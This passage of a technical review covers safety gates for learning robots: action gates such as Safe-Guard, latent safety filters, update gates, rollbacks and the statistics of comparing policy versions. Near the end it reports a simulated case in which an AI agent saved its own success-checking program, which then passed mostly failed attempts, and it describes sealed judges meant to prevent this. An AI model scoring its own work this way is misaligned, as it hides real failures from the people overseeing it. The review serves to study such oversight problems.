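The 400-trial run shows that this is realistic. The policy proposed 9,936 chunks, of which 178 were hazardous. Safe-Guard rejected 666 chunks, but only 146 of them (21.9%) caused a hazard when replayed from their saved starting points.

The same arithmetic applies to ContactGuard, which Zheng and colleagues tested on a real two-armed robot with 50 attempts at each of four grasps. A failure here means a bad grasp, which may be harmless. With a cup, the monitor caught 22 of 25 failed grasps and wrongly aborted 2 of 25 good ones, so 92% of its alarms were correct. If only 1% of grasps failed, about 10% of its alarms would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates. The rates also varied with the object. The monitor caught every failed grasp of a box but aborted a quarter of the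 good ones, and with a towel it caught only 76% of failures.

Whether false alarms matter depends on what the robot does after one. A Safe-Guard retreat took 1.4 seconds on average, so 80 false alarms would add just under two minutes to the 16 minutes that 1,000 chunks take, which is a small delay for preventing nine hazards. If each alarm called a person instead, they would be called about every 11 seconds, nearly always because of a false alarm, and would soon stop taking the calls seriously.

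Engineers can move the threshold to choose how many false alarms to accept. In the 160-trial run, lowering it from 0.60 to 0.30 reduced the share of hazardous trials from 12.5% to 5.6% and raised the share of chunks rejected from 3.1% to 9.8%.

### Staged hazards on a real arm

Shan and colleagues also tested Safe-Guard on a UR7e, a single industrial arm. They first adapted Safe-Guard with 258 examples from ten real trajectories, each checked by a person. Then they staged three kinds of hazard in 20 layouts each and added 60 hazard-free control layouts.

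| Scenario | Hazards without a gate | Hazards with Safe-Guard | False alarms in controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle in the arm's path | 14 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Cup near the table edge | 15 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Hand approaching too low | 14 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Total | 43 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 3 of 60 |

The six remaining hazards were two toppled bottles, three cups that fell off the table, and one push against the table with more than 15 N of force. Shan and colleagues did not trace the causes of these hazards, although they had done so in simulation. Two observers who did not know which gate was running judged the outcomes.

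A collision check based on a depth camera left 19 hazards and raised nine false alarms, so geometry was much less useful when the robot had to measure it. The adapted ContactGuard-style monitor left 11 hazards. Safe-Guard left 23 when trained only on the real examples and 25 when trained only in simulation, so it needed both kinds of data.

The drop from 43 to 6 is strong evidence that the gate works on these hazards. But with 60 runs, the true rate of remaining hazards could be as high as about 20%. The scenarios were also fairly close to the training data. In the low-approach scenario, the team lowered the target by 3 cm, which is one of the changes the training software makes. The policy's own mistakes may be harder for the gate to detect.

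Predicted images on the real arm blur after about 0.3 seconds, but Safe-Guard uses the image predicted for 1.07 seconds ahead. Even so, removing the predicted images raised the number of hazards from 6 to 13. A blurred image may still show roughly where the arm will end up, but probably not whether a fingertip will catch the rim of a cup.

### What changes when the policy learns

Fine-tuning would change the policy's proposals with each update, and Safe-Guard's catch rate depended on where the proposals came from. With the same threshold, the version that caught 92.5% of the deliberately produced hazards caught 79.3% of the policy's own hazardous proposals in simulation.

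*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed monitor as the policy changed. The study replayed 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real SO-101 arms, switching the task and the policy's weights partway through. The monitor gave a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one in 62% of comparisons before the switch and 53.6% after it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Because the task and the weights changed together, the experiment does not show which caused the drop. Unlike Safe-Guard, the monitor uses the policy's internal features, which change whenever its weights do.

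Safe-Guard does depend on the policy for its predicted images, which come from the policy's own network. The video expert is frozen, but the action expert learned during its original training to pass it information about the chosen chunk. When Shan and colleagues left out the part of training that teaches this, the images predicted for a specific chunk were no more useful than the ordinary ones. Fine-tuning the action expert for reward alone could gradually have the same effect. Keeping a frozen copy of the original network for the predictions should avoid this, but would use some extra memory. Shan and colleagues also acknowledge that the policy may propose a chunk with a hazard the video expert cannot predict, and that the gate may accept it. A frozen copy would not solve that problem.

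Training can also steer the policy towards the hazards that the gate misses. Suppose a policy proposes 100 hazardous chunks and the gate catches 90. Training makes the rejected chunks rarer because they earn no reward, while some of the ten that get through may finish the task faster and become more common. If the policy then proposes 10 hazardous chunks that the gate catches and 20 that it misses, the detection rate has fallen from 90% to 33% and the number getting through has doubled, although the gate is unchanged. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) tested a learned hazard critic on the actions its trained policies chose and found that it classified a "non-negligible fraction" of the unsafe ones as safe.

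A policy can also have the opposite problem and keep proposing actions that the gate rejects, as Wu and colleagues' robots did when they got a filter only after training. CBF-RL discourages such proposals with a penalty. If Safe-Guard's rejections triggered the penalty, it would fall mostly on harmless chunks, since 520 of the 666 rejections were false alarms. The penalty would still be informative, because the gate rejected 82% of hazardous chunks and only 5.3% of safe ones. But it could also teach the policy to avoid safe close work, such as hanging a mug on a hook, the task on which Safe-Guard rejected the most chunks.

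*SEVI* (2026) uses a learned gate in reinforcement learning on a real robot. The gate hands control to a recovery behaviour when an action looks risky or when the risk prediction seems unreliable. The second condition is a sensible precaution when newly proposed actions may be unlike anything in the gate's training data.

Another option is to keep training the gate. Jadhav and colleagues refitted only the last layer of their monitor after each run, based on whether the run had succeeded, and the share of correct comparisons after the switch rose from 53.6% to 65.6%. However, their monitor did not intervene. When a gate rejects a chunk, it can't learn from the outcome because the chunk is never executed.

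On hardware, the only sure way to find out whether an alarm was correct is to run the flagged action. Zheng and colleagues did this when they tested ContactGuard. After an alarm, the robot paused for five seconds with the gripper open and then continued the grasp. This is acceptable when the worst likely result is a cup pushed aside, but not when a knife is moving towards a hand.

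## Frozen perception and hazard models that are wrong: latent safety filters

Safe-Guard's forecasts came from the same network as the policy's actions, so training the policy could have degraded them. Many designers prevent this by freezing the *encoder*, the network that turns each camera image into features, a list of numbers that summarises the image. All later networks work from these features instead of the pixels.

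If a policy and its action gate share a trainable encoder, training the policy to reach the goal faster also changes the features the gate receives. When a bin at the edge of the image rarely affects the reward, those features may gradually stop representing it. The gate can then no longer detect the bin, even though its own weights haven't changed. With a frozen encoder, the same image always produces the same features, however much the robot's behaviour changes.

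Freezing the encoder also keeps the networks that depend on it usable. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that a world model trained on an encoder's features stops working once the encoder changes. Each of their world models took one to two days to train. An encoder is also safer to freeze than SLowRL's value function, which kept rating states by the wrong physics. Changes in physics affect an encoder less, because a bin looks much the same however the robot walks.

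### A safety filter for a walking humanoid

Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, built an action gate with frozen encoders for the Unitree G1, a 1.32 m, 35 kg humanoid. A simple program steers the robot straight towards its goal by setting a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate, and a separate controller moves the legs. The gate sits between the program and the controller and can replace these three commands with safer ones. The gate learned from real data, while the walking controller stayed the same.

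Separate encoders process the camera images, the LiDAR readings (distances measured by a laser scanner) and the state of the robot's body. Li built versions with the camera, the LiDAR or both. Each version pairs a safety critic with a recovery policy, as Recovery RL did. The critic and the policy first learned in a simulated copy of the laboratory, with blue bins as obstacles.

To adapt the gate to the real robot, a person drove the G1 by remote control 157 times while it recorded its sensor readings, its commands and the distance d to the nearest obstacle. The safety signal at each moment was

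h = d − 1.0 m

so it was negative whenever the robot was within a metre of something. Li froze all the encoders and trained the critic and the recovery policy on these recordings alone, without further robot trials. No half-trained gate therefore controlled the robot during tuning, and the only exposure was while a person was driving.

### Whether the robot can still avoid failure

The critic's score also accounts for the future by estimating whether any sequence of commands can still keep the robot safe, a calculation known as *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*. Engineers traditionally do this with equations of motion and a few variables such as position and speed. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) instead used the features and predictions of a world model in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. They called the result a *latent safety filter*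 because a network's internal features are usually called latents.

If z stands for the current features and z′ for the features after the next action, the value is

V(z) = min{ h(z), max V(z′) }

where the maximum runs over all possible actions. V is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Suppose the humanoid is 1.3 m from a bin, so h is 0.3. If its best command leads to a state worth 0.1, the current value is 0.1. If the robot is moving so fast that even the best command leads to a state worth −0.2, the value is already −0.2, although the robot is still outside the one-metre zone. The filter hands over to the recovery policy when the proposed command would bring the value below a threshold.

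For hazards that can't be expressed as a distance, Nakamura and colleagues replaced h with a classifier trained on images labelled safe or unsafe. In simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one sequence, the value was already negative when the outer blocks began to tip at step 14, and they had fallen by step 28. Over 50 attempts, the filter reduced the share with a toppled block from 36% to 20%, and the arm finished every attempt. A critic using Recovery RL's formula reduced the share to 22% at its stricter setting, but left 70% of attempts unfinished.

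Nakamura and colleagues also tested the filter on a real Franka arm lifting an open bag of sweets, with a fixed policy that had learned a bad grip. The filter cut the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, which is consistent with a drop from 11 of 15 runs to 4. They had labelled the training images by hand, and the recordings included 150 deliberate spills. They caution that such a filter is guaranteed only to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

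### Results on the humanoid

Li tested each filter in simulation, then on the real robot before and after tuning. The robot tests used ten fixed layouts, each with a bin on or near the direct path. In the table, "with prediction" means that the filter checked a world model's prediction of the next state.

| Filter | Simulation: success / collision | Robot before tuning, of 10 | Robot after tuning, of 10 |
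|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% / 49% | 0 / 10 | 0 / 10 |
| Camera | 72% / 30% | 2 / 8 | 4 / 5 |
| LiDAR | 79% / 20% | 5 / 3 | 7 / 1 |
| Camera and LiDAR | 79% / 18% | 6 / 2 | 8 / 1 |
| Camera, with prediction | 74% / 27% | 2 / 8 | 5 / 4 |
| LiDAR, with prediction | 75% / 23% | 5 / 2 | 7 / 1 |
| Both, with prediction | 82% / 19% | 6 / 2 | 8 / 1 |

The first row's simulation figures add up to 104%, but a success requires no collision, so at least one figure is slightly off.

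Tuning helped every version. Over all six filters, trials with a collision fell from 25 in 60 to 13, and successes rose from 26 to 39, which is a good improvement from 157 recorded drives. But even with the best filters, the robot hit the bin in one of ten trials, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 39%. The bin was also the kind of obstacle used in the simulation, and Li lists other obstacles as future work.

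With the camera filter, the robot still hit the bin in half the trials. The frozen encoder may be partly responsible, because real and simulated images of the same bin can produce different features, and tuning could not correct the difference. But Li did not try an unfrozen encoder, so the experiment does not show how much freezing helped or hurt.

None of the filters kept the robot a metre away from the bin. Even the best filter after tuning let the robot come within 0.68 m of the bin's centre on average. In the example that Li maps, the bin stood between the start and the goal, which were 2 m apart, so the robot could hardly have reached the goal without entering the one-metre zone. In practice the limit acted as a buffer, and collisions measure safety better than the sign of h.

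The world model made little difference, perhaps because it predicted only one step. If a step lasts one camera frame, the robot moves less than 2 cm per step. FARL's gate, by contrast, summed the predicted risk over several steps.

### When the features do not contain the hazard

A latent safety filter can miss a hazard because the encoder never captured it, because the world model predicted the wrong outcome, or because nobody labelled it as unsafe. Each cause has a different remedy.

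*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) demonstrated an encoder failure in simulation. A planner steered a ball through a maze that contained a block visible to the camera. The encoder belonged to a world model trained to predict its own future features, and such training can succeed even if the encoder doesn't represent everything in the image.

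One test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The encoder produced almost identical features for both scenes in every pair. The filter therefore rejected the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. No filter can do better if it receives identical features for both scenes, because it cannot tell them apart.

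Testing only the overall acceptance rate would have hidden the problem. Mootz and colleagues set the threshold so that the filter would accept about 2% of hazardous actions. It accepted 1.8% overall, but 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block. The overall rate stayed low because most hazards involved the fixed walls, and the filter could predict those from the ball's position.

Adding the safety labels to the world model's training helped little, and the filter then separated only 10% of the pairs. A second encoder trained on the safety labels alone separated 86% of the pairs and reduced the share of accepted block hazards to 2.9%. It refused 16% of safe actions, compared with 30% for the original encoder.

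A second encoder cannot help if the hazard is not in the image. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested safety filters on a real Franka arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate, with a temperature limit of 72 °C. A filter with an ordinary camera failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. A filter that also had an infrared camera lifted it in all 20.

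Kim and colleagues then trained a world model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones, so that it needed the infrared camera only during training. This filter also lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It still could not measure the temperature, so it often lifted the pan earlier than necessary. But unlike the first filter, it had learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger.

### When the world model predicts a safe outcome

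Even if the features contain the hazard, the world model may predict the wrong consequences. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that must avoid a certain region. The training recordings never showed the car entering that region. When the world model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, it showed the car jumping to a safe place elsewhere. A filter that relies on this prediction would not intervene.

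Their remedy, UNISafe, treats high uncertainty as a failure. It trains several networks to predict the next features and measures how much they disagree, beyond the random variation that each of them expects. If u is this disagreement, the safety signal becomes

min{ h(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ε is the highest acceptable disagreement and κ is a scaling factor. With h at 0.3, κ at 1, ε at 0.5 and u at 0.9, the signal is −0.4, so the situation counts as a failure although the predicted scene looks safe. Seo and colleagues set ε from held-out recordings, so that familiar situations rarely exceed it. Because the reachability calculation uses the new signal, the recovery policy also learns to stay in familiar situations.

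UNISafe was tested with a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. Each method ran from 1,000 starting positions with the same fixed policy. LatentSafe is the filter of Nakamura and colleagues.

| Method | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Cautious value estimates (CQL) | 63% | 33% | 4% |
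| Cautious value estimates (COMBO) | 47% | 41% | 12% |
| Trained only on successes (SafeOnly) | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe with disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with variance of predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| UNISafe with largest expected noise | 64% | 25% | 11% |
| UNISafe with estimated data density | 66% | 24% | 10% |

UNISafe with disagreement had a third fewer failures than LatentSafe and slightly more successes. It intervened in about 38% of steps, compared with 7% for LatentSafe. The UNISafe version based on prediction variance had slightly fewer failures still, but left more than a quarter of attempts unfinished. Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 recorded failures on a real arm playing Jenga, and the tower collapsed less often with UNISafe than with LatentSafe.

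UNISafe works only if the networks that measure the world model's uncertainty disagree when they are wrong. They learn from the same recordings, so they can all make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) gave a simulated car a slippery patch that raised its speed by half. Neither the world model nor the networks had been trained with the patch, and the networks kept agreeing until the car hit an obstacle. ACoFi, another filter, adjusts its threshold when its value function disagrees with the target used to train it. That target depended on the same wrong world model, so the value function stayed consistent with it and the car crashed again.

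*The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* reports the same weakness in simulated driving. The features of the current image contained information about the obstacle, but that information faded in the predicted features. Disagreement between networks indicated an obstacle no better than chance.

Cao and Bansal measure the error directly. At each step, their filter does the following:

1. It compares the features that the world model predicted for this moment with the features of the image that has just arrived.
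2. It uses the recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, up to a fixed maximum.
3. It searches within that radius for the features with the lowest safety value.
4. It calls the recovery policy if that value is below the threshold.

When the slippery patch makes the car travel further than predicted, the error rises, the radius grows and the filter intervenes earlier. The filter needs at least one wrong prediction before it can react, so it can't protect against a sudden event that is over within a step or two.

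In a simulated task, an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Cao and Bansal first tested the filters with the world model's ordinary errors and then made the errors worse by changing its time step or delaying its images:

| Method | Ordinary errors | Larger errors |
|---|---|---|
| LatentSafe and ACoFi | more failures than the new filter | many more failures than the new filter |
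| UNISafe | more failures than the new filter | fewest failures, but many unfinished attempts |
| Cao and Bansal's filter | fewest failures, with comparable success | highest success rate, with more unfinished attempts than before |

A real Franka arm replayed recorded attempts to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, for 480 runs in all. With familiar motions, every filter prevented many of the failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out suddenly, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented hardly any failures, while UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many. When the images arrived ten frames (about two thirds of a second) late, the best of the older filters prevented half as many failures as the new one. Because the runs replayed fixed commands, they do not show how the filters would perform while a policy was learning.

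Missing information can also make an outcome unpredictable. Kim and colleagues had a robot arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A spill was visible to the camera once it had happened, but whether the bottle was full was not visible beforehand. For more than half of the actions that caused a spill, the world model had predicted less than a 20% chance of one.

Kim and colleagues fixed this by lowering the threshold until the camera-only filter missed an acceptable share of recorded spills. In new trials, it let through 14% of pours from a full bottle, but it also blocked 82% of harmless pours from an empty one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, the filter allowed the same share of spills and blocked only 40% of the harmless pours.

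### When nobody labelled the hazard

Like the air hockey robot's limits, a latent safety filter covers only the hazards that somebody has specified, even if its features and predictions are correct. Li's signal measures the distance to obstacles, and a staircase leading down is not an obstacle, so the signal would not teach the humanoid to avoid it.

UNISafe detects some unlabelled hazards, provided they are unfamiliar. In one test, Seo and colleagues trained it on 1,000 drives that never entered the dangerous part of a map, and gave it no examples of failure. It recognised the danger zone with a balanced accuracy of 94% because its predictions became uncertain there. If the recordings had included unlabelled drives through the zone, the networks would have learned to predict those drives, and the uncertainty would have disappeared. More practice data can therefore make such a filter less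 likely to detect an unlabelled hazard.

Users can add a hazard later without retraining. *AnySafe* (2025) trains a filter using many different images as the forbidden outcome, and the user then supplies an image of what the robot must avoid. This saves time when a new danger arises, but only if somebody notices the danger and the encoder represents it.

### What freezing protects, and what it costs

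Freezing the encoder prevents an update from removing information about a hazard from the features, but it does not guarantee that the gate will still classify the hazard correctly. Li deliberately retrained the critic, so the same features could receive a different score afterwards. Keeping the gate's decisions unchanged also requires freezing its critic, world model and threshold.

Freezing an encoder that never captured the hazard makes the omission permanent. A critic on top of the maze encoder could train on any number of collisions with the block without learning to recognise it. Cao and Bansal's filter would not help either, because a block missing from both the predicted and the observed features causes no prediction error.

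Freezing the encoder does not correct wrong predictions either, and they may become more common as the policy changes, as with FARL's fixed world model. Neither freezing nor training the encoder adds labels for unlabelled hazards.

Freezing a general-purpose encoder can also make a safety filter less effective from the start. Tabbara and colleagues compared frozen encoders with encoders trained further as part of the filter, in three simulated tasks. Further training reduced violations in 16 of 18 comparisons. With one version of DINOv2, a widely used vision network, it cut the average number of violations per attempt in a driving task from 48.6 to 30.7. But the filter also became more cautious, and the share of attempts that reached the goal fell from 44% to 26%.

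A reasonable compromise is to train a separate encoder on labelled hazards for the gate and freeze it before the policy starts practising. If engineers later change that encoder, they have to retrain the world model and critic, then set the threshold again.

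## Testing an update before release, and undoing it

An update gate is a fixed rule for deciding whether a retrained policy or safety filter may run on the robot. Engineers keep the old version and run both versions on held-out trials, which were not used in training. They release the new version only if it does at least about as well as the old one. After release, they keep measuring performance and restore the old version if it drops, which is called a *rollback*.

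The test can stop a bad version before the robot relies on it. A rollback undoes a version that passes the test but performs badly later, though only after the robot has run it for a while. Both depend only on how the new version performs, and neither limits how far an update moves the policy, which is what PPO's clipping is meant to do.

### Twelve deliberately damaged versions

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Without Losing Identity*, built a system that stores every learned robot skill as a numbered version. It covers six simulated manipulation tasks, but they tested the update gate and the rollback on only one, in which two arms insert a peg into a hole. In each of four training runs, they replaced three of the 13 new versions with damaged copies, made by adding random noise to all the weights. They compared three rules:

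- Release every version.
- Run the new and current versions for 30 fresh episodes each, and release the new one only if its mean reward is no more than 10% lower.
- Release every version, but restore the previous one if mean reward falls more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.

| Rule | Damaged versions caught | Average drop in reward when a damaged version arrived | Undamaged versions rejected or reversed |
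|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | none | 14.5% | none |
| Gate | 12 of 12 | none | 22.5% |
| Rollback | 9 of 12 | 17.6% | none |

The gate's perfect score is weak evidence of its accuracy. Qin and colleagues chose the amount of noise so that damaged versions would lose well over 10% of their reward, and the measured losses ran from 16.0% to 36.4%. A gate with a 10% tolerance will reject nearly all such versions, so they say the calibration nearly guaranteed the result. The experiment does not show how the gate would handle a version that is 8% or 12% worse.

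The rate at which undamaged versions were rejected is more informative. It was zero in two runs, 40% in another and 50% in the fourth. Some of those rejections may have been right, because ordinary training can also make a policy worse, and nobody checked which rejected versions were sound. Others were probably due to chance. If the standard deviation of the reward across episodes is 30% of its mean, the difference between two 30-episode averages has a standard deviation of about 8% of the mean. A new version exactly as good as the old one will then appear more than 10% worse about one time in ten.

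The rollback rule caught all nine damaged versions in three of the runs but none of the three in the fourth, where the measured drops of 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4% were all within the rule's 15% tolerance. In a further test with milder noise, the rule never triggered a rollback while average losses stayed below about 13%. The overall rate of nine out of twelve is therefore a poor guide to how often the rule would catch a bad version elsewhere, since that depends mostly on how bad the version is.

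Both rules also miss a slow decline, because they compare each version only with recent ones. If every version is 5% worse than the one before, the gate releases them all. The median of the last three rounds is the value from two rounds earlier, so the rollback rule always measures a drop of just under 10%. After 13 rounds the policy has lost almost half its reward without triggering either rule.

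Comparing each version with the original policy would catch this decline but miss another kind. In an example from Ma and Wu (2026), *When Validation Stops Learning*, a skill's success rate rises from 30% to 90% and then falls to 26%. With a tolerance of five points, the last version would still pass a comparison with the original 30%. Ma and Wu therefore keep a reference version for each task and replace it only when the test data show, with high confidence, that the newer version is at least as good.

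### A shield that stopped the robot

Qin and colleagues' system also has a shield, which checks each command against a speed cap, the edge of the workspace, a keep-out zone and a force limit. In an earlier version of their paper, they reported that the shield blocked every unsafe action and took 2.3 milliseconds per decision. They withdraw the safety claim in the current version because the shield had been preventing violations by stopping the robot.

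They found two mistakes. The keep-out zone was a 10 cm square, and the software added an 8 cm margin on every side. The resulting 26 cm square lay in the middle of the arm's workspace, and whenever the hand was inside it, the shield replaced the whole command with zeros. The evaluation program also failed to pass on the hand's position and used (0, 0, 0) instead. That point is inside the zone, so the shield blocked every command regardless of where the hand was.

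Qin and colleagues then gave the shield the correct positions and tested it against scripted unsafe commands, with 50 episodes per task with the shield and 50 without:

| Task | Violations without and with the shield | Reduction | Commands replaced by zeros | Success without and with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 7,806 → 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Place | 9,165 → 70 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 0% → 0% |
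| Stack | 10,072 → 0 | 100% | 99.8% | 0% → 0% |
| Fit a nut on a peg | 8,469 → 152 | 98.2% | 98.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Several objects into bins | 8,847 → 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Two-arm peg insertion | 6,099 → 3,973 | 34.9% | 75.1% | 2% → 0% |

On five tasks, the shield removed 98% to 100% of the violations, but the robot completed none of the tasks. The success rates alone do not prove that the shield caused the failures. Those five tasks also had a success rate of zero without it, and four of them used untrained policies because no trained ones were available. On the two-arm task, the success rate fell from 2% to 0%, a difference of one episode. The discarded commands are much stronger evidence, because a robot that receives almost nothing but zeros can't finish a task and can hardly leave the workspace.

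The two-arm task still had so many violations because the shield checked only the first arm's position. The force limit also did not work as described, because it never used a contact force and was in effect a second speed limit. These problems do not affect the results for the update gate, because the shield was inactive during those runs.

The original test recorded violations, blocked commands and computing time, but not whether the robot finished its task, so a shield that blocks every command would get a perfect safety score. Qin and colleagues recommend first checking that a shield lets a known good motion through, and only then testing it with unsafe commands. An update gate can fail in the same way if it counts only violations, because it would release a policy that had learned to stand still. Counting only successes would release a policy that finishes its task but chips mugs.

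### How many trials a comparison needs

A gate can guard against bad luck by demanding statistical evidence. Luo and colleagues trace this idea to *high-confidence policy improvement*, which Thomas and colleagues published in 2015. The method returns a new policy only if, at a chosen confidence level, its performance is above a chosen lower bound. Applied to two versions of a robot policy, the rule is to release the new one only if

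D − t > 0

where D is the measured difference between the success rates (new minus old) and t is a margin for chance. A gate that only has to rule out a serious decline can replace the zero with a small negative number, such as −0.05.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a value for t that holds whatever the true success rates are, as long as the trials are independent. With n trials of each version, the chance that the measured difference exceeds the true one by t or more is at most

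e^(−nt²)

For 95% confidence, exp(−nt²) must equal 0.05, so nt² = ln 20 ≈ 3.0, where n is the number of trials of each version and t is the margin. A margin of 10 percentage points (t = 0.1) therefore requires about 300 trials of each version, or 600 in all. With 30 trials of each, the margin is √(3.0/30) ≈ 0.32, or 32 percentage points.

Suppose the old version succeeds in 18 of 30 trials and the new one in 24. The measured gain is 20 percentage points, but the bound is still consistent with the new version being 12 points worse, so the gate would keep the old version.

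Approximate formulas give narrower margins. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) describes software that improves robot policies automatically. The paper's approximate formula gives a margin of about 25 percentage points when each version has 30 trials and success rates are near 50%. The software releases a new version immediately only if the success rate rises by at least 1.5 times the margin. Otherwise, it runs a further comparison from matched starting conditions. Even a rise from 15 to 24 successes out of 30 would need that further comparison.

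### Starting both versions from the same place

Testing the old and new policies from the same starting conditions helps because most updates leave most behaviour unchanged. If both versions pick up a cup from the same position, or both drop it, that pair of trials shows no difference. Only pairs in which one version succeeds and the other fails count for or against the update.

Hoeffding's inequality depends only on the range of possible results, so a thousand pairs give the same margin whether the old and new versions always agree or often disagree. A paired test counts the disagreements. If the new version would fail in 5% of the situations where the old one succeeds, the chance of seeing no such failure in n of those situations is 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 59.

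Ma and Wu check several tasks over many successive updates, and want at most a 5% chance of ever accepting a bad update. They therefore allow a much smaller chance of error in each check. In their example with three comparisons, confirming that an old skill has not become more than five points worse takes at least 117 pairs with the paired test and 4,229 with the range-based one. Both tests use the same overall error limit, so the paired test is easier to pass without allowing a higher risk of accepting a bad update.

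### When a gate prevents learning

Ma and Wu tested the gates in a very simple simulator, where a policy chooses how hard to push an object and succeeds if the object stops close enough to a target. The policy started with two versions of the task and had a chance to update as each of eight more arrived. The experiment ran 32 times, for 256 updates in all. An update counted as good if it improved performance on the new version by at least five points without reducing it by more than five points on any old one.

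When every gate was run on the same series of updates, the range-based gate admitted none, even with 20,000 test episodes per update. The paired gate admitted none with 200 episodes, 31.6% with 2,000, and 89% with 20,000, and it never admitted a bad update. Even 200 test episodes per update is a lot on a physical robot.

In a second experiment, the decisions affected what the policy learned next. Each gate had 2,000 test episodes per update:

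| Rule | Updates adopted | Final success over ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0% | 31.4% |
| Adopt every update trained only on the new task | 100% | 28.1% |
| Adopt every update trained with *replay* | 100% | 100% |
| Range-based gate | 0% | 31.4% |
| Paired gate | 37.1% | 59.6% |

Replay mixes stored data from old tasks into training on a new one so that the policy does not forget the old tasks. Adopting every update trained with replay led to the best learning by a wide margin. None of these updates damaged an old skill, so a test before release could only have delayed them. When updates were trained on the new task alone, adopting all of them left the policy worse than one that never learned anything, because each update wiped out earlier skills.

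A gate is therefore more useful when training often produces bad versions. Luo and colleagues describe two simulated studies in which gates helped. In one, an AI agent repeatedly rewrote the software around a robot's policy. Accepting every revision made the robot worse within a few rounds, while accepting only revisions that beat the current version raised the success rate from 51% to 67%. In the other, a policy reached 73.8% success when the system adopted only verified improvements, compared with 65.8% when the system fine-tuned on a fixed schedule.

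The pushing experiment also involved nothing that could break. If a bad version can crush a workpiece, rejecting some good versions may be worth the lost learning. But a gate that never accepts anything protects the robot no better than leaving the policy alone, and it uses thousands of trials. Ma and Wu therefore propose reporting both how many useful updates a gate misses and how many bad ones it accepts. In the second experiment, the paired gate missed 60.4% of its opportunities.

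### Who scores the trials

Even a large test is misleading if it scores failures as successes. Luo and colleagues report a simulated case in which an AI agent saved its own program for checking whether attempts succeeded. The program later passed 699 attempts, 91% of which had failed. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two similar runs without the program.

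*Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a *sealed judge*, an evaluator whose data and schedule are hidden from the software that trains the policy. The paper compares it with the judges that training systems normally use. In a simulated task of putting objects in a basket, a learned classifier accepted 65 of 196 failures as successes in one round. The policy had begun to fail while holding the object at the edge of the basket, which looks like success.

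Even correct scores were not enough when the test scenes were too familiar. In simulated driving, Huang and colleagues ran the test with true scores from the scenes that the training system used for evaluation. It accepted 8 of 15 new versions, and all of them drove worse in a city that training had not included. When the test used scenes from that city instead, it accepted 11 of 12 real improvements and none of the 59 worse versions. For a robot arm, held-out trials should include objects and positions that were not in the training.

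### The cost of testing on a robot

Testing an update to within 10 points takes 600 trials, or ten hours if each attempt and its reset take a minute. ResFiT's humanoid learned to pick up a woolly ball in 134 practice attempts, so testing that update this precisely would have taken more than four times as many attempts as the practice.

Testing also means running the new version on the robot before anyone knows whether it is safe. If 1% of its attempts cause a violation, 300 trials will produce about three violations. Even 300 trials without an incident would be only weak evidence that a version doesn't cause harm in rare cases.

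Stopping a test as soon as the result is clear saves trials. An ordinary confidence interval does not allow this, because each extra look at the data is another chance to mistake noise for a real gain. In Huang and colleagues' simulated comparisons with no real gain, checking an ordinary method's result after every ten driving logs raised its false acceptance rate from the intended 2.5% to 5.9%. They use a *confidence sequence*, a wider interval that stays valid however often somebody checks it. In their main driving runs, it reached the same decisions as a test on all the available frames while using 47% of them.

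A handful of physical trials can be inconclusive even if the updated policy does better in every one. Huang and colleagues drove a full-size electric van with two versions of a published driving policy, one of which had received additional reinforcement learning in simulation. In six pairs of drives on a route with a left curve, the newer version got further every time, by 10.4 m on average. If neither version were better, that would happen by chance only once in 64 times, so the improvement is probably real. But the confidence sequence for the gain ran from −50% to +57% of the route, and the test remained undecided. Even a real improvement does not necessarily make a policy good enough to release. In every pair, the safety driver had to stop both versions before the end of the curve.

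### Simulation as the first test

Engineers can run thousands of simulated trials overnight, so it makes sense to reject obviously bad versions in simulation first. Luo and colleagues recommend starting with software tests, then moving to guarded physical trials within stated limits. They add that success in simulation alone cannot show that contact is safe or that a version works with the hardware.

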